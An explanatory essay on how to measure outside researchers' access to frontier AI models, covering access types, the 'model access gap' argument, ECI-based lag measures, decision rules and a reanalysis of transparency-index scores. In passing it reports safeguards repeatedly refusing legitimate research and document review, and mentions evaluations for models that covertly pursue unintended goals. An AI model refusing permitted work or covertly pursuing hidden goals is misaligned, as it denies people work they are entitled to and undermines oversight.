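# How to measure outside researchers' access to frontier AI models over time

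## Who counts as an outside researcher, and what kinds of access there are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models and mostly keep them on their own servers. Customers use these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Other developers publish their models' parameters, known as open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change the models. Outside researchers study or test a developer's models without being its employees. They include academics, independent researchers, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. When a model's weights aren't published, what these researchers can learn about it depends on the access the developer gives them.

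Many outside researchers believe they have less access to frontier models than they used to. That claim is too vague to check unless they specify what kind of access they mean. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into three parts: which piece of the model a person can reach (outputs, weights, training data), what the person may do with that piece (sample it, inspect it, modify it), and which group the person belongs to.

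### Four groups of outsiders

The largest group is the public with an API account. It includes anyone who can pay, including many academics and small safety organisations, who get the same access as other customers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to users of ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's "new frontier model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release to 17 November and gives the API price as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $40 per million it writes.

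Other researchers apply to a developer's programme or are picked for it, and receive access that ordinary customers do not. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are open to applications from organisations that do security work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a model called Mythos, which the public could not buy, so that they could find and fix security flaws in their own systems.

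Contracted evaluators test models under an agreement with the developer, often before release. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A newer body, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which, according to the company's staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports both the pilot and an Illinois law that may increase contracted evaluators' access by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028.

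The last group is government institutes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report partly funded by Google, says that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and carry out evaluations.

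Averaging over these groups would hide how differently their access can change, as it did in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, sets out the sequence. At the start of the month, a White House executive order provided for the US government to preview certain new models before any other party. The preview was voluntary and covered models above a classified capability threshold. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos. A week later it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Three days after that, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so some insiders lost access too. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers. In under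 two weeks, the government's position improved, the programme's members gained and then lost access, and the public had a frontier model for a few days.

### What a developer can hand over

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access black-box when a person can only send inputs and study the outputs, grey-box when the person also sees some of the inner workings, and white-box when the person has the whole system, including its weights. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and deployed the model. These labels cover at least seven different things a researcher might receive.

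The most basic kind of access is sampling, in which the researcher writes prompts and reads the replies. This is enough to run a standard test or to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats sampling as the least access an auditor should have, partly because queries are easy to repeat and the results match what users will see. Casper and colleagues stress that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

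Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. A researcher who wants to know how often a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question can use them to read the figure off a single reply, instead of asking a hundred times and counting, and her estimate has less noise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list this gain in precision. They also give a reason for developers to be wary, which is that outsiders have used log probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

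Fine-tuning means training a model further on the researcher's own examples. Its classic use in safety research is to find dormant abilities. If a model fails a dangerous task but succeeds after a small amount of extra training, it probably had the ability all along and the original test missed it.

Reasoning traces (also "chains of thought") are the steps a model writes out before its final answer. They help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back. A developer may show the raw trace or only a summary, which is much less useful to study.

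Helpful-only models are trained to follow instructions but do not get the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who queries one gets closer to the upper limit of what the model can do for a malicious user, and can compare the results with the public version's to see how much protection the refusals provide. The evaluator may use the same interface as any customer, so a record that lists only API features would miss this kind of access.

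Access to a model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) lets researchers do interpretability research, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could allow most of this work without giving the weights away. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, a researcher could run any procedure on the developer's machines but could not copy the weights.

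Access to information about training doesn't require an interface to the model. A researcher can use a description of the training data to check whether it included a benchmark's questions. If it did, a high score may reflect only memorization.

The colour labels do not sort these seven neatly. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, whereas Hurel and colleagues put it under grey-box. Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box evaluator may see reasoning traces, while the RUSI report places the raw trace one level deeper. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for a company that has the logs and system prompts of a model it deploys but no access to the internals. A count of "grey-box access" pooled from these papers would be meaningless. The most useful convention is to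 keep "white-box" for weights and activations, use "grey-box" for partial privileges such as token probabilities or fine-tuning, and record the specific feature wherever possible. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, also start from specific features, asking what minimum access a given piece of research requires.

### Studying a model and working with one

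A safety researcher may want to study a model or use it to help with research, and these uses require different kinds of access. Someone who studies deception in language models wants to fine-tune the model, examine its internals, and write the beginning of its reply to see how it continues. Someone who wants an AI system to write code, run experiments or check proofs needs the strongest model available, at a price they can afford, without refusals that interrupt the work. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier may work very well for studying deception but rather badly as a research assistant.

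Access that helps outsiders study a model may also do little to help them with their other research. Around 2023, OpenAI gave outsiders the base version of GPT-4, the model before its training as an assistant, fairly freely, according to a participant in the discussion under Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026). Most people did not care for it because it was so much less useful than the finished product, but it was valuable for some kinds of study. In a more recent example, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for a pre-release evaluation. This does not mean that METR's staff could also use that version for their own research.

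### The argument that a gap is opening

Cleo Nardo's tag page *Third-party model access* (2026) defines a "model access gap" as the difference between what a frontier developer's employees can use and what external safety researchers, auditors and "other actors trying to make the future go well" can use. A small gap is called "parity". Nardo's mid-2026 post, the fullest statement of the worry about this gap, deliberately includes a wide range of outsiders: evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic groups, theorists, and people who build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It leaves out the general public and rival developers. Nardo is concerned with models much more as assistants than as objects of study.

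Nardo expects publicly available models to run three to six months behind the best internal ones, and argues that this lag will put outsiders at a growing disadvantage. The argument rests on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's work. If uplift grows exponentially, a three-month lag always reduces it by the same factor, but if it grows faster than that, the factor rises over time. Nardo cites the AI Futures model, a quantitative forecast of AI progress, in which insiders who do software research have an uplift of 2.8 in June 2028, against roughly 2 for people whose models are three months old. In May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the same lag reduces uplift by a factor of about 20, up from about 1.4. Nardo adds that this probably overstates the disadvantage, since outsiders tend to work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software. The argument also depends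 on faster-than-exponential growth, which is a prediction.

The post names five possible causes of a gap, in descending order of how much Nardo expects each to matter:

1. Non-release: the developer never offers its best models outside, or offers them only to partners such as the military.
2. Deployment lag: release comes, but months after internal use began.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get the model wrapped in refusals and filters that do not bind insiders.
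4. Cost and rate limits: the model is on sale, but outsiders cannot afford to run it at the scale insiders do.
5. Elicitation methods: insiders can fine-tune a model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

Commenters objected most to the third item, Nardo's claim that safeguards were not yet a problem and that no external safety researcher seemed to be complaining about refusals. One said that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for work on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy. A researcher at Forethought, which does conceptual work on strategy, had been blocked reasonably often in about five days with Fable, while doing little more than reviewing documents. Another commenter had given up on Fable for experiments with small models after repeated refusals. Apollo did not have access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. This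 evidence is anecdotal, and a further commenter had put about two million tokens of interpretability work through Fable with no trouble. Still, it is enough to make the ranking doubtful, because by mid-2026 some people were already losing working time to safeguards on a model that anyone could buy.

Nardo thought it plausible that Mythos-class models would be the last generation on general sale. A commenter questioned this on financial grounds, asking how developers could keep their revenue growing if they stopped selling better models. Nardo then put the chance at "maybe 10%" and suggested testing the prediction by whether a campaign group such as PauseAI UK could use the next Claude. The public release of GPT-6.2 Astra is mild evidence against an end to general sales, but it does not settle whether OpenAI held back a better model. The release also went against the expected trend in cost,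 at least by OpenAI's own account, in which GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

There is also a case for optimism about the fifth cause. According to a reply that otherwise agrees with Nardo, developers will want to rely less and less on trusting their own employees, so they will have to build fine-tuning tools that stay secure even when the user is hostile. Once such tools exist, it becomes easier to give outsiders access to them.

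The post's mechanisms are plausible, and its list of causes is a good guide to what needs measuring. But it is an argument and a forecast, with no data series. Its main factual claim is that the best internal models were unavailable to the public and to nearly all of the listed outsiders in late June 2026. That describes a single moment, so it can't show a trend. Nardo acknowledges that such forecasts can go badly wrong. Before Mythos, Nardo would have guessed that the main obstacle would be weak security at outside organisations. Then Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for the critical systems they run, and soon afterwards the obstacle was nationality.

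### A scale for distance from the frontier

To know how much weaker an older model is, one needs a measure of capability as well as a lag in months. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α; the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch fits all these numbers together from published results, with a 90% interval around each model's score. The units are arbitrary, with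 Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%, and on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, from 39% to 59%. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a gap of two or three points between neighbouring models may not reflect a real difference in capability. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. That table has the original GPT-4 at 126, while Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data, gives 122, so anyone who compares two dates should take both values from the same edition. Epoch AI also warns of some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they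 are. This bias matters here because many outside researchers depend on open weights.

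## Stating the claim so that data could refute it

"Access is narrowing" combines four claims. Outsiders may have fewer features to work with (depth), fewer outsiders may get access (breadth), the models they can use may fall further behind the frontier (recency), and the terms of use may get worse (conditions). These can change in opposite directions. If a company withdraws log probabilities and opens its best model to five hundred more laboratories in the same month, access shrinks for researchers who relied on log probabilities and grows for the new users. Each claim therefore needs its own measure, with a unit and a denominator, calculated separately for each group of outsiders.

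### Depth

The unit is a feature. A researcher fixes a list, such as the seven kinds of access described above, and calculates:

feature coverage = listed features the group has on the best model it can use ÷ all features on the list

A group that can only sample from a model and read its raw reasoning has coverage of 2/7, or 29%. The list has to stay the same at both dates. Otherwise, a developer who invented a new tool and gave it only to employees would lower everyone's coverage, even though no outsider had lost any access. New features can go on a second list that starts when they appear.

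The words "on the best model" make a large difference to the count. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compares companies on the deep access they give to safety researchers. It lists the public weights of Gemma 3 for Google DeepMind and of Grok-1 for xAI, and labels both models "non-frontier". Both companies would therefore get credit for open weights, but only if the count included features on any model. A developer could keep every feature on an old model and remove them all from its newest, and the any-model count would show no change. That count is still worth recording separately, because some research works well on older models.

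A percentage also gives every feature equal weight, regardless of how useful it is. Kembery and colleagues warn that the phrase "spectrum of access" can suggest that usefulness rises in a straight line as a developer opens up more of a model. Log probabilities don't help someone who needs to fine-tune, so the features gained and lost should be reported alongside the percentage.

### Breadth

Here the unit is an organisation or a person:

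breadth = members of a named population with a stated level of access ÷ all members of that population

Companies that announce access programmes tend to report the number of partners without the size of the field. Suppose a programme grows from 10 partners to 20 while the field grows from 50 organisations to 200. The number of partners has doubled, but the share of the field with access has fallen from 20% to 10%. Following the original 50 organisations shows whether established groups kept their access, and recounting the whole field shows whether newcomers can get in.

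Nardo's post on the model access gap names around thirty organisations and academic labs, which would make a reasonable starting list. But a count gives them equal weight, and *Model access for third-parties* allows that three to five organisations could capture most of the value. Anyone who holds that view should name those organisations in advance and count them separately. Access can also be very deep for very few people. For example, Anthropic's entry in the Future of Life Institute comparison lists a single researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had received employee-level access.

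Some of the data will be missing. A METR employee wrote in the discussion of Nardo's post that, to their knowledge, METR had made no public statement about its level of access, and later added an exception for models whose evaluations METR had published. Such cases should count as unknown. The share then becomes a range, from its value if every unknown is a no to its value if every unknown is a yes.

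The result also depends on the date of the count. For Fable 5, a count on 10 June 2026 would have included any paying customer, but a count on 16 June would have been zero because Anthropic had by then suspended the model, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. It is safer to add up the days on which each organisation had access and divide the total by all the organisation-days in the period.

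### Recency

Let F(t) be the highest ECI of any model in existence on date t, and B(t) the highest ECI of any model the group can use on that date. Then:

gap in points = F(t) − B(t)

gap in months = t − s, where s is the last date on which F(s) was no higher than B(t)

The second formula measures how long ago the frontier was at the level that outside researchers can access now. The gap for a longer period is the average of the daily gaps.

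Epoch AI did this for open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It found an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) and an average lag of four months. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and treated an open model as level with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The definition has to include this rule for ties, because the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher.

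Comparing the release dates of two models misses differences between models of the same age, though it would be simpler. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, give the example of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day but have clearly different scores. A group with access only to Sonnet would have had no lag by release date.

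*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal website, measures the lag from the earliest date any proprietary model reached a given score to the date an open model with that score was released. It uses a different composite scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By this method GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. This is the lag on release day, when it is shortest, whereas Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks after release when no newer open model has replaced it. The methods also treat ties differently. If the frontier did not advance for four months and outsiders then caught up, the earliest-date rule would give a lag of four months and the formula above would give zero. The page adds that its lag does not show how far an open model is from the top score, since GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

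The trend in the gap can depend on whether it is measured in points or months. A group that stays four months behind has a gap of 3.3 points if the frontier rises by 10 points a year and 5 points if it rises by 15, so its gap in points can grow by half without any developer changing its release policy. Months are the better unit for a complaint about how developers behave, and points are better for a question about what outsiders can do.

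### Conditions

No single unit covers the terms of use, so this claim needs several small measures:

- Refusals: requests refused ÷ requests sent, from a fixed set of legitimate research prompts.
- Cost: the price of running a fixed study on the best available model ÷ the group's research budget.
- Time: working days of access before release, summed over evaluations ÷ number of evaluations.
- Publication: agreements that let the developer block or edit findings ÷ all agreements examined.
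- Legal protection: companies with a written safe harbour ÷ companies in the panel.

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a safe harbour, fast-track appeals for researchers blocked by a company's moderation, and stable, clearly labelled model versions. Each is a yes-or-no item that someone can check on a company's website once a year.

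Claims about how long evaluators get with a model also need a denominator. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that evaluation periods had been longer in some recent cases, although evaluators still generally got days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers said they were getting far less time than before and often shared one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. The testers may well be right, but the January paper describes particular evaluations and the July article quotes an unspecified number of testers, so the two together don't establish a trend. A list of every known pre-release evaluation, with its length in days, would show whether evaluation periods are getting shorter.

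Axios also reports that security benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build because larger tests use more computing power. The same study can get cheaper each year while an adequate study of the newest model gets more expensive. The first price reflects the developer's terms, but the second is the one that shows whether outsiders can still do the work. Cost already determines which model some researchers use. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at poorer universities and in the Global South often rely on free or older models, so the "best model a group can use" has to mean the best one it can pay for.

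### Absolute and relative access

An invented example shows how access can improve and worsen at once. Over one year, the frontier rises steadily from an ECI of 140 to 155, while the best model that a group of academics can use rises from 138 to 150. The academics have gained 12 points, but their gap to the frontier has grown from 2 points to 5, and they end the year four months behind.

These numbers can be roughly converted into task lengths. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that still holds, the academics' model can handle tasks about five times as long as a year earlier, and the frontier model has gone from handling tasks 1.3 times as long as the academics' model could to handling tasks twice as long as it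 can now.

Whether this is good or bad news depends on what the academics want to know. Suppose that models start to recognise when they are being tested once they reach an ECI of about 145. To study this, the academics need a model above 145, which they lacked at the start of the year and have at the end. A stronger model elsewhere doesn't affect the experiment. The absolute level is also what matters for finding out whether a method for reading a model's internals still works on models that reason at length, provided the academics have the right features, or what a criminal could do with a model that anyone can buy.

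Suppose that another behaviour first appears at 152. The academics cannot see it, and the size of the gap determines how long they must rely on people who can. The gap is the relevant measure for checking a company's claims about its newest model, or for finding a danger before the company uses the model internally. It is also relevant to Nardo's worry that outsiders with weaker assistants will fall behind the people whose work they are trying to check.

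I would guess from the argument that people who say access is narrowing usually mean the gap, but their words suggest that the absolute level of access is falling.

A fall in the absolute level would mean the best model available to the group got worse, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The two need separate results.

### Why the measured gap is a lower bound

Outside evaluators test some models before release, but Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results are public. A company's strongest internal model may have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. The true frontier is therefore at least as high as the measured one. If the score for the group's own best model is accurate, the true gap is at least as large as the measured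 gap.

This problem makes the measure useless for ordinary API customers. Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier as the best model publicly or commercially available on a given date. That suits their question of how far the models in published papers trail the ones researchers could have tested. But under that definition, a customer who can afford the best model on sale always has a gap of zero, however much better the developers' unreleased models are.

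A lower bound on the gap at each date also does not give a lower bound on how much the gap changed. In the invented example, the measured gap grew from 2 to 5. If companies' unreleased models were 6 points ahead of the measured frontier at the start and 1 point ahead at the end, the true gap shrank from 8 to 6. A claim about the trend therefore needs separate evidence of how far ahead the unreleased models are, and dated release lags provide some of that evidence.

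### What to fix in advance

The gap between the best models developers have and the best models outside researchers can use widens suddenly when a developer builds a better model, and narrows when outsiders get something comparable. The choice of starting date can therefore make access appear to improve or worsen. Later access looks better when compared with the months when OpenAI had GPT-4 but had not released it, and worse when compared with the period just after the release. Whoever measures access should record the starting date and the length of the periods to compare before anyone sees the results.

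Gringras and Salahshoor made their claims refutable by registering a time-stamped plan, using a frozen April 2026 edition of the ECI, and listing results that would count against them. They claimed, for example, that papers on reasoning models rarely disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. This claim would have failed if at least half of the papers had disclosed it. They also planned to repeat their main tests against a frontier limited by price, but could not because they lacked past API prices, which are easy to record at the time but hard to recover later.

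However, their rule for the trend is too lenient to borrow. They would have counted a slope against their thesis that the gap persists if its whole confidence interval lay below zero. Under the same rule, a perfectly flat line would not refute the claim that access is narrowing.

It is better to report the four measures separately and let readers weight them than to combine them into one index, because the choice of weights can determine whether the index rises or falls. In an invented example, average feature coverage falls from 60% to 40% and breadth rises from 30% to 60%. With equal weights, the index rises from 45 to 50. With 70% of the weight on features, it falls from 51 to 46, and with 60% it does not change. An index can also move while access stays the same if its indicators change between editions, as those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index have. Gringras and Salahshoor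 report the components of their gap separately and leave the weighting to the reader.

### A decision rule

The verdicts below are about access, so a growing gap counts as narrower access. They apply to one group of outsiders, two periods chosen in advance and, for recency, a single edition of the ECI.

| Claim | Access narrowed if | Access widened if |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Average coverage falls across a matched panel of companies, and more companies cut features than add them | Average coverage rises, and more companies add features than cut them |
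| Breadth | The highest possible later share is below the lowest possible earlier share | The lowest possible later share is above the highest possible earlier share |
| Recency | The 90% interval for the change in the gap lies wholly above zero, in both points and months | The interval lies wholly below zero, in both points and months |
| Conditions (each measure separately) | The measure worsens by more than a margin set in advance | The measure improves by more than that margin |

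Any other result counts as no detectable change. If the gap grows in points but not in months, the frontier has sped up and outsiders are following with the same lag. This is worth reporting but does not count as narrowing under this rule. The unqualified claim "access is narrowing" is justified only if at least one of the four claims comes out as narrowing and none as widening.

"No detectable change" can mean that access held steady or that the data are too poor to tell. The width of the interval around the estimate distinguishes the two. Suppose the smallest change that matters is 2.5 points, which corresponds to tasks about 40% longer by Epoch's rough conversion. An interval from −1 to +2 would refute the claim that the recency gap has grown by at least that much, but an interval from −4 to +6 would leave the claim open.

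Epoch AI's figures for open weights can be used to test a claim of change. The earlier edition of its comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the average gap at around 7 points and three months, against 8 points and four months in early 2026. Epoch calls the newer gap slightly larger, but the 90% interval around the 8 points extends down to 7, and the extra month is smaller than the two-month difference that the rule for ties can make. The periods also differ in length, at 34 months and five months. Until someone recalculates both periods from one edition of the index, with an interval for the change itself, these figures show no detectable change.

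## What transparency indices show about access

The best-known figures on how open AI companies are come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses, and the index covers some that are far from the frontier. The team announced in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The following spring, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) put the two numbers directly below a passage headed "Model access is becoming more controlled". Only a small part of the index concerns what outsiders can do with a model, even though a reader could easily mistake the fall for a measurement of access.

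### How the index is made

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team scores companies. The team writes 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, picks the companies to assess, and gathers what each has disclosed about its flagship model. Two team members score every indicator separately and discuss any differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. A company's total is the number of indicators on which it earned a point. The indicators fall into three domains: "upstream" (data, labour and computing power), "model" (properties, access, risks and release) and "downstream" (use, policies and monitoring).

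Each company then sees its draft scores and can contest them. This stage raised the 2025 average by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. A company's total score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the team.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The index team |
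| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | The companies, in their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) seems to have appeared. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is the journal version of the 2025 paper. The AI Index that Help Net Security covered is a separate annual Stanford report that repeats the 2025 FMTI figures. The newest FMTI scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, so they do not cover access in 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists those models as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and ten others.

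### Where the 17 points went

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and the 2025 editions, so they form a matched panel.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
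| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

(In places the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Only 46 and 31 reproduce its published average of 40.69.)

The panel's average fell by 6.1 points, about a third of the headline drop. The rest came from changes in which companies the team scored. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, and without them the 2024 average would have been 2.7 points lower. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by another 8.5 points.

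The panel's average also depends heavily on which companies are included. The average for the eight companies other than IBM fell by 10.8 points. It fell by 13.5 points for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models matter most to the safety researchers who complain about access. It fell by only 1.9 points for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years.

The companies in that last figure may have lost points mainly because they stopped writing their own reports. In 2025 the companies that wrote reports averaged 54, and the six for which the team had to search for information averaged 25. A company can use its report to publish facts that no search would have found. Such disclosures also explain much of the rise from 37 to 58, since the 2024 reports disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators per company on average. But a company that has become more secretive may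 also be less willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that cover inherently public things, such as released weights or terms of use, which a search is unlikely to miss. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others 3.5. The companies without reports therefore scored about three-quarters as much as the rest on the public items, but less than half as much on the whole index. Both explanations seem to be true, and the missing reports probably account for a good part of the gap.

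The team's search method has also changed. In 2025 it added an AI agent, which found information the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on 8. The team did not use an agent in 2023, when it last relied on its own searches for every company.

Companies' willingness to report may be a better sign of how they treat outsiders than their scores are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. That is a real loss of cooperation with one group of academics, but the team contacted 19 developers in 2024 and 23 in 2025, including Chinese companies it had not scored before. Among the nine companies in the panel, participation fell from nine to seven. It could not have risen, because every company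 scored in 2024 had filed a report.

The new indicators are the hardest change to correct for, because many of them are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Until someone scores the 2024 disclosures again under the 2025 rules, nobody knows how much of the panel's 6.1-point change comes from stricter scoring and how much from companies disclosing less.

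Information about training is one of the seven kinds of access described earlier, so for that kind the index is direct evidence, and it shows several important developers giving outsiders less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta described in detail how it had limited the behaviour of Llama 2 but published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral lost 15 points in the upstream domain alone and now has none there. IBM gained 12 upstream points over the same period, but that doesn't help a researcher find out whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data of o3. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed that kind of overlap.

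### The nine indicators that concern access

Nine of the 2025 indicators, worth one point each, concern what outside researchers can do with a model or the terms they work under. Changes in these indicators could explain at most nine points of the 17-point drop in the average score, and may explain none of it.

| 2025 indicator | What earns the point | What it rewards | Nearest item in 2023 and 2024 | Companies with the point (of 13) |
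|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The flagship's weights are public | Access | A comparable item | 5 |
| Intermediate tokens | End users can see text the model generates on the way to its answer | Access | None | 8–12 |
| Researcher credits | A published procedure for giving outsiders API credits | Disclosure | Broader questions about model access | 5 |
| Specialized access | A statement on whether the company gives special access, with rough numbers of users | Disclosure | Broader questions about model access | 2 |
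| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Disclosure of the outside bodies that tested the model before release | Disclosure | Whether outside parties evaluate risk | 2 |
| External risk evaluation | Disclosure of the parties contracted to evaluate risks | Disclosure | Whether outside parties evaluate risk | 5 |
| Versioning protocol | Published rules for naming and retiring versions | Disclosure | A comparable item | 7 |
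| Responsible disclosure policy | A defined process for reporting flaws | A published policy | None | 1–9 |
| Safe harbor | A published policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators | Disclosure | None | 1–9 |

Only the items on open weights and intermediate tokens measure whether outsiders have something they can use. The item on intermediate tokens is loosely worded, since its one-line definition does not distinguish a raw reasoning trace from a summary. Publishing a responsible disclosure policy is partly useful in itself, because a researcher who finds a flaw needs the published process to report it. Companies earn the other six points by describing what they do.

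A company can therefore give access and earn no point for it. Anthropic has no point for specialized access because only Amazon and IBM disclosed both that they gave it and how many users had it. Yet the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies lists an outside researcher to whom Anthropic gave employee-level access. A company might also earn the safe harbor point without protecting researchers. As the item is worded, publishing a policy of taking legal action against researchers who test its models might be enough, although the scorers would presumably object.

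The two items on outside evaluation have a similar weakness for measuring trends. If a developer names three evaluators in both years but cuts their time with the model from three weeks to three days, its score stays the same under the definitions above.

### An access subscore for 2025

A subscore counts how many of these points each company earned. The 2025 paper has no table of every company's score on every indicator, but its text and group averages are enough to determine the scores on six of the nine items.

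Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned the point for each of researcher credits, specialized access, open weights and external risk evaluation. For versioning, they name six companies that did not earn it, and the count here assumes that this list is complete. The scores on pre-deployment evaluation can be inferred by subtraction. It is one of five indicators the paper groups under "Risks", on which the 13 companies earned 21 points in total. Nine companies published a list of the risks they had considered, four published risk evaluations, one made its evaluation reproducible, and five disclosed their outside contractors. These account for 19 points, leaving two for pre-deployment evaluation. IBM earned one, since it earned every point in the group. The other must belong to Writer, which earned two points in the group and is absent from the lists for evaluation, reproducibility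 and contractors.

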